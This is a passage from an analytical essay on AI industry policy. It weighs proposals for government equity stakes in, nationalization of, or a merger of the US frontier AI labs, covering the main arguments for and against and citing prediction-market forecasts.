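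Tighter control could also cost US labs foreign sales. The Cairo Review warns that foreign customers may prefer open Chinese models that Washington can't withdraw at short notice. With five labs, a customer cut off from Fable 5 could turn to OpenAI or Google, but after a merger the remaining alternatives would mostly be Chinese.

### From control to ownership

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Fortune (2026) reported that the partnership could pay dividends to ordinary Americans, which might ease their fears of economic disruption. On June 10, Trump said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public, according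 to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

The idea came partly from the industry. Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth from AI. By July he wanted every leading AI company to contribute 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's 5% was then worth about $42.6 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's reported November valuation.

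Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on June 2, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, place representatives on the companies' boards and pay dividends to Americans. Half of OpenAI alone would be worth about $625 billion at the November valuation. Investors would almost certainly challenge the tax in court.

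Trump already had a precedent in Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel's ownership of its chip factories fell below 51%. That clause discourages Intel from splitting up, so the terms of a stake can influence a company's structure even when the government doesn't interfere in its management. A stake in an AI lab could in principle include a clause rewarding the lab for merging with another, though none of the proposals made in 2026 does.

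Intel is one of many companies in which the administration has taken a stake. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that there were roughly 20 by June, Lichtenberg reported. The stakes include ordinary shares, rights to buy shares later, and "golden shares" that carry a veto over certain decisions. The administration has made so many of these deals that it could plausibly make another with an AI lab.

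As far as is publicly known, no frontier lab had agreed to give the government shares by early December. Neither the September accord nor the labs' contributions to the Genesis Mission included equity. Accounts from the summer differ on who was negotiating. Early reports described preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicts them about Anthropic.

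### What a public shareholder could change

The government can own stakes in several companies without merging them. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61% of General Motors and a smaller stake in Chrysler, and the two carmakers continued to compete. With 5% of each lab, the government would have even less power to combine them, because the people who control the labs today would stay in charge.

A much larger public fund could still change how the labs behave, because it would profit from all of them. Suppose OpenAI could spend $10 billion on a training run that would take $12 billion of profit from Anthropic, for a net gain of $2 billion. A fund that owned half of both companies would gain $1 billion on its OpenAI shares and lose $6 billion on its Anthropic shares, so it would vote against the run. It would have the same reason to oppose price cuts, and blocking them would hurt customers.

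Sanders's fund might therefore slow the race without a merger if its shares carried enough votes. It might also favor a merger if that looked more profitable. A fund with 5% of each lab would have the same incentives but almost no votes.

There are other objections to a small stake. Lichtenberg points to OpenAI's projected loss of $14 billion in 2026 and asks whether taxpayers would be funding a bailout. Techdirt describes the proposed 5% as a payment to avoid Trump's hostility. Taxpayers would pay nothing for donated shares, so they could not lose money on the purchase. They could still lose in other ways, because officials who held $62.5 billion of OpenAI stock would have a reason to go easy on the company and to rescue it if it got into trouble.

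### What supporters of nationalization want

Some writers want full public ownership. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They think both companies may prove unprofitable, since new models lose their value within months and cheaper open models follow closely behind. They propose that if investors give up on the companies, the government should take them over and split each in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional utilities, regulated like water or electricity suppliers, would run the computers.

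Schneier and Sanders's plan is closer to a merger than most. They want to replace "perpetually dueling training runs" with scientific cooperation, and to limit training based on its cost and public benefit. But they call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social", so their laboratories would abandon the goal that makes others want a national project. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. The government might then own a lab's machines and weights without employing many of the people who knew how to improve them.

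Their condition has not been met either. Since August, Anthropic has gone public and OpenAI's valuation has risen. Investors had not rejected either company by December, although this does not show that either will ever make lasting profits.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, and he would nationalize the companies without waiting for a collapse. Some readers of the October column thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France paid its industrialists heavily when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s. In a preface to the November reprint, Ackerman answers that the owners should get nothing and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This plan fails legally because the act no longer allows the government to take companies and the Constitution requires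 compensation. His political argument doesn't depend on those details. It is about who holds power over AI, and he could get what he wants with five public labs as well as with one.

The opponents mostly fear government control in any form. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argues that a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch its citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He compares this to China's social credit system in remarks quoted by Fortune. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects minority government stakes as well as full ownership. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and expects that if the government owns part of the industry, officials will start choosing which companies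 and technical methods to support. He would rather tax companies broadly and regulate them under general rules.

Thierer's argument applies most strongly to a merger, which would end the competition he wants to preserve. It applies less to a passive 5% stake in every lab, since equal stakes give officials no reason to favor one lab over another. Sacks's worry depends more on who controls the models than on who owns the shares, since a government could do much of what he describes by contract.

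Altman has come closer than any of these writers to endorsing a single national project. In March 2026 he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that he did not know what would happen, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The remark suggests that at least one lab's chief executive might not resist a merger on principle, although what he actually proposed a few weeks later was a wealth fund.

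Most of the 2026 debate is therefore about how to divide AI's profits and give the public control over AI. Neither goal requires merging the labs, and people who distrust concentrated power have a reason to prefer several labs.

### What could still bring a merger about?

A war is the most plausible cause of a forced merger. Courts defer to presidents more in wartime, and Wilson's takeover of the railroads began eight months after the United States entered the First World War. A war over Taiwan would also make pooling much more valuable, because it could cut off most new AI chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, a merger of all five labs would gain 11 months over OpenAI. If a blockade cut that growth to 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be about three years. Even then, the government could order that the chips go to one lab without dissolving the other companies.

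The frightening incidents of 2026 led to a restriction on one model, reporting requirements and the voluntary accord. A much worse accident or attack, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, would probably have a different effect. Congress might stop frontier training or close the lab responsible, which would reduce the number of projects without merging any. Officials would have a reason to combine the labs if they concluded that rivalry between them had caused the disaster and that rules could not restrain that rivalry.

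A sudden Chinese lead would create pressure for a national effort, but the government has faster options than a merger. It could give the best American lab more chips and power, tighten export controls, or pay several labs to pursue different methods. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA and then spent heavily on competing contractors. If the Chinese lead came from a new idea, a merger would be a poor response because it would replace the five labs most likely to rediscover that idea with one.

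A smaller merger could happen without a national emergency. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, a rival might buy it. Antitrust law is more tolerant of a merger when the company being bought faces collapse, can't reorganize in bankruptcy and has looked for a buyer that would harm competition less. The administration might welcome the deal as a way to keep the weights and staff in American hands. A sale to another frontier lab would cut the number of such labs from five to four. But the richest buyers would include Amazon and Microsoft, and a sale to either might leave the number at five.

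OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a voluntary route to partnership. If a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter says this might apply, for example, when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By the end of 2026 some forecasters thought AI that advanced was near, and OpenAI was still competing. Before OpenAI assisted a rival, its directors would have to agree that the rival was ahead and shared their values.

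### Obstacles to combining the labs

Personal history makes that agreement unlikely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024. The nearest attempt at a merger came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, days after firing Altman, approached Dario Amodei about combining the company with Anthropic, and he declined. Both companies had better reasons to merge then than they do now, because OpenAI was in chaos and Anthropic was far smaller.

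The companies' value is a further obstacle to a merger. When shareholders expect a lab to be worth trillions of dollars, its managers need a very good offer to give up its independence. A voluntary merger would avoid the legal fights that a seizure would bring, but the companies would have to agree on how much of the new project each would own, and each would value its own models most highly.

Officials who mainly want AI on favorable terms also have less reason to seek a merger when they can buy from five rival labs. Intelligence agencies and the military already use the labs' best models. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to companies that had accepted them. A single lab would have much more power to refuse, unless the government also controlled its management.

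That reasoning would fail if contracts stopped delivering what officials wanted. For example, all five labs might refuse a military use, or spies might keep stealing from them because none would accept the cost of proper security. Even then, before turning to a merger, the government could make security or cooperation a condition of buying chips and operating data centers. A merger would achieve more than such conditions mainly if the goal was to pool compute or end the race.

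### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites have posted many questions about nationalization, but none of those discussed here directly asks whether the frontier labs will merge. The answers also depend heavily on the definitions. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate odds for "hard" and "soft" nationalization by January 1, 2030.

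Its hard version requires that the federal government has "acquired majority ownership and voting rights", or that it exercises "comprehensive control". As a guide, most of these four conditions should hold for control to be comprehensive: the staff have become federal employees with clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies the research, and only it can legally distribute the products. None of these conditions requires the labs to merge.

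The soft version sets a much lower bar. A company qualifies if the government uses controls from at least two of three categories: management, operations and finance. "Permanent government liaisons" with broad oversight authority would satisfy the management category, and "mandatory compliance with federal cybersecurity protocols exceeding standard industry regulations" would satisfy the operations category. A company under both controls would qualify even if it kept its owners, executives and products. Compulsory profit-sharing counts as a financial control, so a mandatory version of Trump's dividend would need only one control from another category.

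| Question | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company (Manifold) | Start of 2030 | 79% | June 2026 |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company (Manifold) | Start of 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
| US government control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 23% | June 2026 |
| Government control of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 |
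| A nationalized organization develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | None | 12% | December 2024 |

The Manifold figures deserve little weight, because only 12 people had taken part in the soft nationalization market by June 2026, and four in the Anthropic one. Still, the traders seem to expect that a government that nationalized one lab would nationalize several, which would put it in a position to merge them. The prices for hard nationalization were 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 30% for xAI and 39% for all other frontier companies together. These add up to 1.34 expected takeovers, counting the other companies as one. Dividing by the 47% chance of at least one takeover gives about 2.9 expected takeovers if any occur.

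The Anthropic market, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, shows how hard it is to distinguish government control from regulation. Its terms count "the power to override the board of directors and executive leadership" on matters including model deployment as control, but exclude ordinary regulation. Two months after that 14% forecast, the government restricted Fable 5 against Anthropic's judgment, which arguably fits either description.

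The terms of one Manifold market, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, come close to describing a national project. The market would count a government project "which becomes the leading AI lab in the country", but not a relationship "only similar to that between the government and military contractors". Aschenbrenner expects the Pentagon to deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing, and under these terms that arrangement might not count even if the labs merged.

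Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, had more participants. By the autumn of 2025, 82 forecasters had answered its question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), and together they put the chance at 20%. The forecast had risen only to 23% by June 2026, after the dispute over Claude and Trump's remarks about equity. A market analyzed by Octagon AI put the chance of government control of an AI company or project before 2030 at 40%. Its deadline was a year later, but that explains only part of the difference. At a constant yearly risk, an extra year would raise Metaculus's 23% to about 31%.

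Bettors also doubted that the government would take small stakes in the labs. Robinhood's *Which companies will the US take a stake in this year* offers contracts that pay if the government acquires "direct equity ownership, voting shares, or equivalent ownership interests" before January 1, 2027. In July, the prices of similar contracts listed by Accrue implied a 16% chance for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic. Anthropic's price had just fallen by more than half. Each contract had attracted only about $1,000 of bets, so a single trader could have moved either price.

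A rough estimate for merger has to combine one of these numbers with guesses. If the Metaculus forecast is right, there is a 23% chance that the government will control some AI company or project by the end of 2028. If half of such cases involved two or more frontier labs, and the government combined those labs half the time, the chance of a forced merger would be about 6%. Both halves are guesses, and the first may be too high, since control of one small company could count toward the 23%. A war would raise the estimate sharply.

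The 6% excludes mergers that the companies arrange themselves. A rival buying a failing lab seems more likely than all five labs merging, because it needs only one willing buyer, one desperate seller and regulators who don't object.
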